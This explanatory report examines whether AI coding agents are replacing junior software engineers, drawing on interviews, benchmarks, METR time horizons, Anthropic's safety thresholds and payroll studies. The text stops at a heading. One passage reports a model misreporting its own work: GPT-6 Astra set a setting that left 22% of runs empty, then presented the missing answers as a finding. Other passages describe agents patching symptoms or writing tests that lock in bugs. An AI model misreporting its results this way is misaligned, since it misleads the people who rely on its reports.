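# Automation of entry-level software engineering and the demand for senior AI talent

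## What is being claimed about junior engineers and senior AI talent?

Companies have long hired many software engineers straight from university, started them on small, well-defined tasks, and promoted those who learned to handle bigger ones. AI systems can now write most ordinary code, and some people in the industry argue that companies therefore need fewer beginners and more engineers with long experience. The argument has drawn particular attention because a founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made it about Anthropic's own hiring.

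### What junior and senior engineers do

Suppose an online shop keeps getting calls from customers who want to correct their delivery address after ordering, and the support team asks for a button that lets them do this. A senior engineer first asks what happens if the warehouse has already packed the parcel, whether an address in another country changes the tax, and whether a thief with a stolen password could redirect somebody else's laptop. The senior decides that customers may change the address until the warehouse prints the label, and only within the same country. The senior then splits the job into a button on the order page, a server function that checks the order and saves the new address, a message to the warehouse system, and some automated tests.

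A junior engineer takes one of these pieces, such as the server function, along with a paragraph describing it. The junior finds the right place in the existing code, writes perhaps a hundred lines, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues read before it joins the shared code. The senior reads it and notices that the code doesn't handle two address changes arriving in the same second, and the junior fixes it. The company first releases the button to one customer in a hundred while the senior watches the error reports, then to everyone a week later. If parcels then go astray, the senior is responsible.

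A junior (or entry-level) engineer is someone in the first few years of work who mostly carries out tasks that others have defined. A senior engineer is an experienced one who decides what to build, divides up the work and answers for the result. In practice the roles overlap. Juniors make plenty of small design decisions, and most seniors wrote a lot of code themselves until recently.

Large companies mark the steps from junior to senior with grades, numbered levels that set an employee's pay range and what managers expect. A new graduate at Google usually starts at L3 and becomes a "senior software engineer" at L5. Amazon starts the same graduate at L4, so the numbers aren't comparable across companies. Grades would be a good way to count juniors, but companies seldom publish them, so researchers often use age or years of experience instead. These measures can give different results. A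 former teacher who takes a first programming job at 35 is a junior by grade and by experience, but a study that defines juniors as workers under 26 would not count them.

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. They employ ordinary software engineers as well as people who design the experiments behind each new model. "Senior AI talent" usually means experienced people in the second group.

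Labs also make and sell coding agents, AI systems that read, write, run and test code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex. A person describes a task, and the language model answers with an action, such as opening a file or running the tests. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop repeats until the tests pass or the model stops for another reason. In the online shop, an agent could take the paragraph meant for the junior and return a pull request.

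### What Jack Clark said

The best-known version of the claim comes from Jack Clark, who made it in two interviews. Clark co-founded Anthropic and heads the Anthropic Institute, the company's centre for studying AI's effects on society.

The earlier one was *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?*, a February 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. Clark said that agents take instructions very literally, so he has Claude interview him about what he wants and turn his answers into a detailed specification, which he then gives to Claude Code. (In the shop, the senior would write that specification.) He also said that experienced people with good intuitions and taste were becoming more valuable, while the value of junior people had become "a bit more dubious". Anthropic had more engineers than two years before, he said, but a larger share of them were senior.

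The libertarian magazine Reason published the later interview, with Nick Gillespie, on 24 June 2026 as *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Clark said Anthropic was now hiring "more people with lots and lots of experience" because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, which quotes these remarks, explains that an experienced researcher used to need a large team to run the experiments that would test an idea, and that Claude now does much of that work. Clark expects the same change to reach the rest of the economy, possibly bringing very fast growth together with a jump in unemployment normally seen only in recessions.

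The Decoder's headline goes well beyond the words it quotes. Clark said that Anthropic was hiring more experienced people, not that it had no need for juniors. He had put it more mildly a week earlier, on 17 June, when he and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, recorded an episode of the Bloomberg podcast Odd Lots. In The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, Clark describes a "barbell" pattern, with more senior hires at one end and, at the other, people very early in their careers who already know the AI tools well. He said Anthropic was still hiring young people, though some teams were hiring "slightly fewer of them than before". This is not obviously a barbell, because a barbell would be thin in the middle and the only decline Clark reported was at the young end.

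In the same conversation, McCrory gave probably the clearest explanation of why anyone would expect seniors to gain. He divides a job into deciding what to do and delegating it, implementing it, and evaluating the result. He thinks AI has advanced fastest at implementation. In the shop example, the junior does nearly all of the implementation and very little of the rest.

Rieseberg (2026), a hiring manager at Anthropic, draws a different conclusion from Clark's. In *Hunger beats tenure*, he sees "a huge opportunity for junior engineers". He argues that an engineer's impact now depends less on years of accumulated knowledge about particular frameworks and libraries, since Claude already has that knowledge. This is one manager's impression of his own teams. Clark's remarks are also impressions, and Anthropic sells a coding agent and benefits when other employers believe the agent can do a junior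 engineer's work.

### Amodei's forecast

Clark's claim differs from a more famous one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, though people often conflate the two. On 28 May 2025, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. One could accept either claim and reject the other, because Clark described how one company was already hiring engineers, while Amodei made a prediction about law, finance, consulting and technology together. Amodei's forecast also didn't mention senior people becoming more valuable.

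Amodei has changed his tone, but he hasn't withdrawn or replaced the number. In May 2026, two Fortune journalists thought he was backing away. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him as changing the narrative, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, connected the softer tone with the stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, Amodei now presented automation as multiplying a worker's productivity. Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further and said he had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to be gone by then.

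Amodei made no such admission. Telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions of* reported that when Bloomberg asked him in June whether the forecast still stood, he said he was "still the same order of concern" and declined to give a new figure. A month later his head of economics, McCrory, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) presented as a rebuttal. I think "rebuttal" is too strong, since the forecast's five years run until May 2030. McCrory's finding counts against the fast end of Amodei's range.

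### Four claims in one

Clark's remarks contain four separate claims:

1. AI can do the work that companies used to give to junior engineers.
2. Companies therefore hire fewer juniors.
3. Demand moves to senior people.
4. In AI labs, it moves especially to people who can direct the development of new models.

It is easy to argue for all of these claims with evidence for only one. Sholto Douglas, a technical lead at Anthropic, says that models now complete one to two days of work on their own, like a junior team member, whereas eighteen months earlier he was writing code line by line (reported in Chinese in Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停*, 2026). Tests of agents on real tasks can show whether he is right, but not how employers respond. If software becomes much cheaper to make, companies may want a lot more of it, and may hire juniors to run the agents.

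Employment records can show whether companies are hiring fewer juniors, but attributing a decline to AI needs separate evidence, because junior hiring can fall for other reasons. On Odd Lots, McCrory agreed that the jobs most open to automation are also the ones in which companies hired heavily in 2021, so some decline was likely anyway. He also mentioned a recent paper that attributes the weakness in young people's hiring to remote work.

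If demand has moved to senior people, companies must be hiring more of them or paying them more. "Senior" also may not mean senior engineers. Clark told Odd Lots that he had planned to hire engineers first and legal scholars afterwards for a new team on AI and the rule of law. He hired only the scholars, because Claude could do much of the engineering they needed. The people he hired were experienced in law, and the engineers he didn't hire could have been at any level.

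The claim about AI labs also assumes that models cannot yet direct research themselves. As evidence, Clark says that a safety researcher gets useful work from nine Claude agents by giving each a different area to explore, while agents without such direction drift into formulaic research. If models learn to choose good directions, labs would have less reason to pay for people who can. McCrory says the big question is when that will happen.

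### Headcount, hires, departures and postings

In this debate, "jobs" can refer to different quantities, which can move in different directions. Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. Hires are the people who join over a period, and departures are those who resign, retire or lose their jobs over the same period. Headcount at the end of the period is headcount at the start, plus hires, minus departures.

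Job postings are easy to collect, and researchers can see them within days, but a posting is only a sign that a company might hire. One posting can lead to ten hires or none, and some people get jobs that were never advertised.

A company can cut its hiring sharply and still have the same headcount years later, because departures usually fall too. Most people who resign do so to take another job, so when employers everywhere hire less, fewer people leave. In June 2026, McCrory described this happening in the US labour market, with a record slowdown for a period without a recession and too little churn for new graduates to get a foothold.

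A hypothetical company has 1,000 engineers, 200 of them juniors. Each year it hires 100 new graduates and loses 100 experienced engineers to other employers. It promotes the graduates out of the junior grades after two years. Then hiring slows across the industry, and the company hires only 50 graduates and loses only 50 experienced engineers a year.

| | Hires in the year | Departures in the year | Juniors at year's end | Experienced engineers at year's end | Headcount |
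|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 100 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Year 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Year 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The company's headcount stays the same. Economists would say that it has adjusted on the hiring margin, meaning that it has fewer juniors because it hires fewer, not because it dismisses anyone. A student graduating in year 1 immediately has half the chance of getting a job there, but the number of juniors takes two years to halve, and the change cannot be seen in total employment figures. Meanwhile, the share of experienced engineers rises from 80% to 90%, even though the company has hired none.

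## Can AI do the work of an entry-level software engineer?

Clark assumes that AI can now do the work companies used to give juniors. This is largely true of single, well-described tasks, for which a coding agent will usually return something a senior can use after checking it. But a junior's job is more than a series of such tasks, and even the best models still fall short on the tests that most closely resemble a whole job.

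### Six kinds of junior work

The server function in the online shop is a typical small feature. To write it, an agent needs the paragraph describing it, a copy of the codebase and permission to run the tests. The agent follows the style of similar functions and often has a pull request ready within minutes, but it misses requirements that nobody wrote down. If the warehouse prints its labels early on Fridays and only the warehouse staff know this, the function will pass every test and go wrong on Fridays. A junior engineer might make the same mistake, but might also have heard about the Friday schedule from a colleague.

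The age of the code seems to matter as well. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed developers at one software company as they adopted AI tools. Adoption raised a developer's monthly pull requests by about 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The newer codebases also use newer technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

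To fix a bug, the agent starts with a complaint, such as "customers in Ireland see the wrong delivery date", and sometimes an error log. It tries to reproduce the fault, traces the cause, changes the code and adds a test to keep the fault from returning. Agents do well when they can reproduce the fault, because they can then test many explanations with little effort. They do worse when the complaint is vague or the cause lies in another company's system, and they sometimes patch the symptom, such as by adding a day to every Irish date. Bug fixes grew faster than any other kind of work that He and colleagues counted. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for features and 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Some of those fixes may have repaired faults that AI had introduced, but the researchers couldn't check this without the company's bug tracker.

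Writing tests used to be a typical first assignment for junior engineers. An agent can write fifty in the time a junior takes to write three, but an agent working only from the code tends to write tests that confirm what the code already does, including its mistakes. For example, if a function wrongly accepts address changes after the shipping label has been issued, the new test may require it to, so someone has to tell the agent the correct rule.

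Migrations suit agents unusually well. A migration moves software from one framework, language or database to another without changing what it does, so the old system is a precise specification, and the agent can check its work by running both versions and comparing them. Companies often gave juniors the dull part, such as making the same change in 400 files. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the company's newest model with helping engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Anthropic is praising its own product here, and the model was working with engineers rather than alone. Migrations go wrong in behaviour that no test covers, and in customer data, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

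Agents also write documentation quickly. They can describe what code does but have trouble explaining why. The rule about printed labels came out of a conversation between the senior engineer and the warehouse staff, and unless someone recorded the reason, an agent can only guess at it. A wrong explanation can stay in the documentation for years because it doesn't make any test fail.

On-call engineers take turns answering alarms, sometimes at night. Juniors usually start with the easier alarms or work alongside a senior. An agent can use the alarm, the logs and the list of recent changes to suggest a likely cause and a remedy, such as undoing the latest release. Good public measurements of how well agents do this are hard to find. If the company only lets an agent read logs, it can do little harm, but an agent that can restart live servers can turn a small outage into a large one.

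### Coding benchmarks

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that are graded automatically. In a common design, the benchmark's creators take the code of a real project from before someone fixed a problem, give it to the model with a description of the problem, and then run tests the model hasn't seen. This is close to a junior engineer's bug fix. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known benchmark of real-world software tasks, have changed quickly. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 solved 80.3% of its tasks and GPT-5.5 Pro solved 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones.

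Newer benchmarks are harder or more specialised. CursorBench 3.2 comes from Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, and tests models inside that editor. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. If a junior costs an employer $60 an hour, $8.23 buys about eight minutes of the junior's time. At that price it makes sense to let an agent try nearly everything first, even though three attempts in ten fail, provided that identifying the failures costs the employer little.

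Terminal-Bench 4.0 is probably the benchmark closest to on-call work, since it consists of long, messy jobs on a computer's command line. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. These scores don't reflect the damage a mistake can do on call, such as taking an online shop offline.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and has a separate index for software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software index and Astra scored 164, although Astra led the general index at the time. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in the next generation of models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206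 tasks from eleven fields but thought it was bad at software engineering. General intelligence scores are therefore a poor guide to which model would make the better junior engineer. An index also only ranks models against each other, so a score of 167 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a new graduate.

Benchmarks leave out roughly the same parts of the job. Someone has already chosen and described the problem, which can be a senior engineer's work. The model has no colleagues to ask and no real operations to disrupt. Scoring is automatic, so a solution can pass even if it is so clumsy that a reviewer would reject it. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

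### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. It first times skilled people on a set of software tasks. According to the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, each task's length is the geometric average of the times of the people who succeeded at it. METR then runs the model on the same tasks. The model succeeds less often on longer tasks, and its "50% time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may take only ten minutes to finish a task that takes people three hours.

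In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. By February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, on a revised set of tasks. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 on both the old and the revised tasks.

These numbers fit Douglas's remark that models now do one to two days of work on their own, but they assume success only half the time, which is a low standard for a colleague. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of fourteen and a half hours at 50% success, but only about one hour at 80%. A manager deciding what to hand over without checking would care much more about the one-hour figure. If checking takes little effort and a failed attempt costs only a few dollars, the longer figure is the useful one.

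The measure is also weakest for long tasks, which now matter most. Of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Every task must have a clear way to judge whether the model succeeded, which a lot of day-long work in a company lacks.

In its latest assessment, from November 2026, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. (Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards.) METR based this judgement mainly on one exercise, in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. The limit to verifiable tasks is important because a junior engineer's work is only partly verifiable.

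### Tests on real work

Epoch tested six models on eleven realistic tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People at Epoch graded the results by the standard they apply to each other, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

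When Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but drew a graph so crowded that it communicated very little. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. They had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch has since partly automated it.

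A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models tested, including the newest, still fell short of the employee standard.

This is good evidence that models can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence about juniors. Most of the tasks are not software engineering. Epoch also compared the models' work with its employees' finished work, while a junior's first attempt often comes back with comments too, as the address function did. A new graduate might well have scored below 65% on some of these tasks, but would then have fixed the experiment and remembered the mistake.

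ORGWorld, a benchmark from December 2026, tests whether models can complete simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Whether AI can do the job may therefore depend on whether the employer pays for the best model, and an answer based on last spring's models is probably out of date.

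Latent Space, a publication for people who build software with AI, concluded that GPT-6 Astra belongs to a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. Its writers had early access to Astra and spent over 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) on every practical task they could think of. Their view deserves some weight because they tried the model on their own work rather than on a benchmark. But they are experts at directing agents, and they chose the tasks and judged the answers themselves. Their experience is good evidence that an expert with Astra needs less help from juniors, but little evidence of how well Astra would do a junior's job under an ordinary manager.

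### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic once used a model's ability to replace an entry-level researcher as a formal threshold for adding safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this threshold AI R&D-4 and defines it as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...". If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to tighten security and explain in writing how it had limited the risk from the model pursuing goals of its own.

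The definition is strict because "fully" excludes a model that does nine-tenths of the job and needs a person for the rest. It is also lenient, because "remote-only" leaves out anything a person would have to do in the office. The job is a researcher's, which overlaps with a software engineer's but includes more work running and interpreting experiments.

Instead of testing for the threshold directly, Anthropic at first checked whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that failed couldn't replace a researcher, but passing didn't show that a model could. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company asked its staff instead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the decision on Opus 4.6 rested primarily on an internal survey of 16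 staff about whether the model could become a drop-in L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate those researchers' jobs.

The sample was small, at sixteen people, and all of them worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer. But people who work with a model every day probably know more about its weaknesses than any benchmark can reveal. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) stated that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

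Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The threshold in the newer versions is whether AI has sped up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April the company clarified that this means progress in what AI can do, not how productive Anthropic's researchers are. So the official threshold no longer directly concerns junior staff. In principle a lab could automate all its entry-level research work without crossing it, if progress depended mostly on senior people or computing power.

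System cards, the reports that accompany each new model, still compare models with staff. In July, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put that model "well below" its human researchers and engineers. Both comparisons are with the whole workforce, which Clark says is increasingly senior, so a model could be well below the typical Anthropic engineer and still match a new graduate.

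In November Anthropic again decided that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's assessment before METR approved it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly disagreed with the decision, citing a METR estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly threefold. Both positions can be right about junior engineers, because a tool can nearly double a team's pace without being able to do any one member's job.

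Latent Space reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly described the model as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. This is a lower bar because an intern, unlike an entry-level researcher, has a supervisor.

### What happened to output

If agents do the work of junior engineers, companies that use them should produce more. Two large studies from 2026 found that they produced much more code.

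A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused all of the doubling. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change among colleagues who hadn't started. In the most cautious version of this comparison, AI use accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once in early 2026, and the data can't separate the effect of better AI tools from other causes. The gain also built up slowly, with output rising only about 12% when a developer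 first adopted the tools.

Engineers don't seem to have gamed the target much by splitting one change into two, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Engineers also didn't have to undo more of the work, since the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

The steady rate of reversals is only partly reassuring, because people reverse code when they quickly notice a fault, not when it works today but will be hard to change next year. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviewers each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and many coped by approving them without comment.

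Something similar has happened in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among the developers with the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

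The company is an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new codebases, and He and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. Adoption raised output by 27% among engineers below senior level, 42% among seniors and 39% among staff engineers, the grade above. The differences between these groups could be due to chance. Juniors at this company used the tools to produce more, as their senior colleagues did, whereas one might expect them to have little left to add if AI were simply a substitute for them.

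Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because too many of today's apparent non-users use some AI. The table gives output after adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), relative to output without them.

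| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, because people still have to review, combine and publish what the agents write. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, so neither can easily make up for a shortage of the other.

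A simplified version with one stage shows how severe that is. Let A be the code arriving and H the human effort spent on it, and let the finished output be (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³) to the power −⅓, where the exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Unlimited code raises it to only 1.26, because by then everything is waiting for people. (The equal weights are for illustration, and the paper's own model has several stages.)

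Even the extra releases may not have found many users. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the study covered and barely changed in the fourth, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise in any of them. The study can't measure quality directly, and it leaves out the internal company software that many juniors work on.

Both studies find that the shortage is in reviewing and deciding, which is mostly senior work. An agent that writes the address function saves the junior engineer an afternoon, but the senior engineer still has to read the function and may have ten more like it in the queue.

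### A junior's tasks and a junior's job

There is a strong case that AI can do the tasks themselves. A senior engineer at the online shop could give an agent the server function, the button and the tests today and have them all back within a few hours, with some mistakes, as a junior's work would also have. The agent might well be the better choice for the shop this quarter, especially since new juniors can take up more of a senior's time than they save in their first few months.

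The shop also hired the junior for the work they would do in later years. When the senior points out that two address changes could arrive in the same second, the junior learns about simultaneous requests and uses that knowledge in the payment system the following spring. An agent starts each new job without that memory unless someone has saved it, for example in a file of instructions that the agent reads first. Such files work, and the shop keeps them when employees leave. But somebody has to notice what is worth writing down, and the file doesn't give the shop a person who can run the next project. New versions of the model bring big improvements in general skill but no knowledge of this particular warehouse.

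Responsibility is even harder to hand to an agent. If the new function sends parcels to the wrong town, the senior can ask the junior what happened, and the junior will try not to repeat the mistake and may stay late to fix it. A company can't hold an agent accountable in this way, so a person has to answer for whatever it does, and that person ought to understand the code. When reviewers approve code without comment, as they increasingly did in He and colleagues' study, someone is responsible for work that perhaps nobody has read properly.

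A third difference is knowledge of the team. After six months, a junior engineer might know that the warehouse manager ignores email, that the payments engineer wants to see any change to refunds, and that the last attempt at a feature failed for a reason people avoid discussing. Juniors learn this by being around their colleagues. An agent could use most of this information if it had it, and companies are giving agents access to more of their messages and documents, so this difference may shrink faster than the other two.

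None of this by itself protects junior engineers' jobs, because an employer that only needs the tasks done can pay for AI to do them and leave other companies to train engineers.

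## How far has hiring of junior software engineers fallen?

American employers have been hiring fewer young software engineers since late 2022, and the shortfall was still growing in the summer of 2026. Its size is less certain. The most quoted figure, 19%, covers many occupations besides software engineering. It also measures a gap between two groups of young workers, so employment fell by less than 19%.

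### The payroll records

The figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford University economists. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million people in the United States. They published the first version in August 2025 and a revision a year later, with data to June 2026. The study covers only full-time workers under 70 at firms with records in every month since January 2021, which is between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

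They also needed a score for how much of each job AI could do. O*NET, a US government database, lists the tasks that make up each occupation. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation's exposure score is an average over its tasks.

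Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these scores to sort occupations into five groups. Dishwashers and plumbers are in the least exposed group, nurses and truck drivers in the middle one, and software developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed. The groups contain about the same number of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed group had 38.3% of the sample's workers and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results monthly on a public dashboard.

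For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the other three groups, 100 workers of the same age became about 110. If the exposed groups had grown at the same rate, they would also have about 110 workers, and 89 is 19% less than that. About half of this shortfall is a drop in employment in the exposed groups, and the other half is growth that happened only in the other groups.

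The first version's 13% estimate isn't directly comparable with the revision's 19%, because the earlier figure was adjusted for each firm's overall hiring. The revision leads with a simpler calculation without that adjustment, which puts the gap at 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the revision, reports that the adjusted estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to analytical choices.

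Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% over the period, so these declines do not amount to mass unemployment. Even in the most exposed group, employment across all ages grew by about 4%. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across all occupations fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses.

The study is striking because of its results for older workers. The table compares employment growth in the most exposed group with growth in the least exposed from November 2022 to June 2026, using a smaller set of firms with records back to 2018.

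| Age | Most exposed group relative to least exposed (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | 3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 3.2 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | 2.9 |

Only the figure for the youngest workers is clearly different from zero. This supports the claim that companies hire fewer juniors, but it is much weaker evidence that demand has moved to senior people, because experienced workers in exposed jobs did only about as well as those in other jobs.

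The shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs arose because firms hired fewer of them. Hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 at every age, much as in the hypothetical company with 1,000 engineers. Departures among young people fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have had the opposite effect.

Workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 18 and 22 in November 2022, so roughly nine in ten of them were too young to be counted in that age group then. Firms have to replace almost the whole group between those dates to keep it the same size. If they hire more slowly, the group shrinks even if nobody loses a job.

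Pay has changed much less than employment. Among new hires, real starting pay rose modestly faster for older people in exposed jobs, which is consistent with firms competing for experience. But among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs. Young software developers' pay, however, rose faster than older developers' pay for a while after 2022, perhaps because firms had cut back most on their cheapest hires. These ADP figures cover only base salary. Engineers at large technology companies receive much of their pay as shares, so a rise in what firms offer senior people might not show up in this data.

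Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI in them, using Anthropic's Economic Index. The index separates conversations in which the user hands Claude a task, which suggests that AI substitutes for the worker, from those in which the user works on it with Claude, which suggests that AI complements the worker. Occupations where users handed over tasks more often lost more young workers, by about 10% for each standard deviation in how often they did so, and this relationship weakens steadily with age. Employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster in occupations where users more often worked with Claude. These are correlations, and Claude's users may not be typical of their occupations.

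### Software developers in the payroll data

The 19% can't be used as an estimate for software engineers, because the most exposed group covers so much office work. The gap hardly changes when the economists leave out computer occupations, so it would exist even if software hiring had been normal.

The paper's appendix and the dashboard track employment by age for software developers as a separate group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth in all the older ones. The pattern is similar for customer service representatives. Among stock clerks, whose work is much less exposed to AI, employment growth has almost no relationship to age, and among home health aides the youngest group has grown fastest.

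Developer employment has moved in the direction Clark describes, with fewer young people and more experienced ones at the same set of firms. Some of the growth in experienced developers comes from ageing. A developer who was 29 in 2022 was 32 or 33 by 2026 and had moved into an older group without any firm hiring an experienced engineer.

Missing job titles affect all of these figures. ADP has no title for about 30% of the sample, so the economists fill the gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. They say this choice doesn't drive their findings, but it does change the size of the effect, though not its direction. Among the youngest workers in the most exposed group, employment in June 2026 was 88% of its November 2022 level with the gaps filled and 92% without. About a third of the fall in that group therefore depends on filling the gaps.

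### Job advertisements

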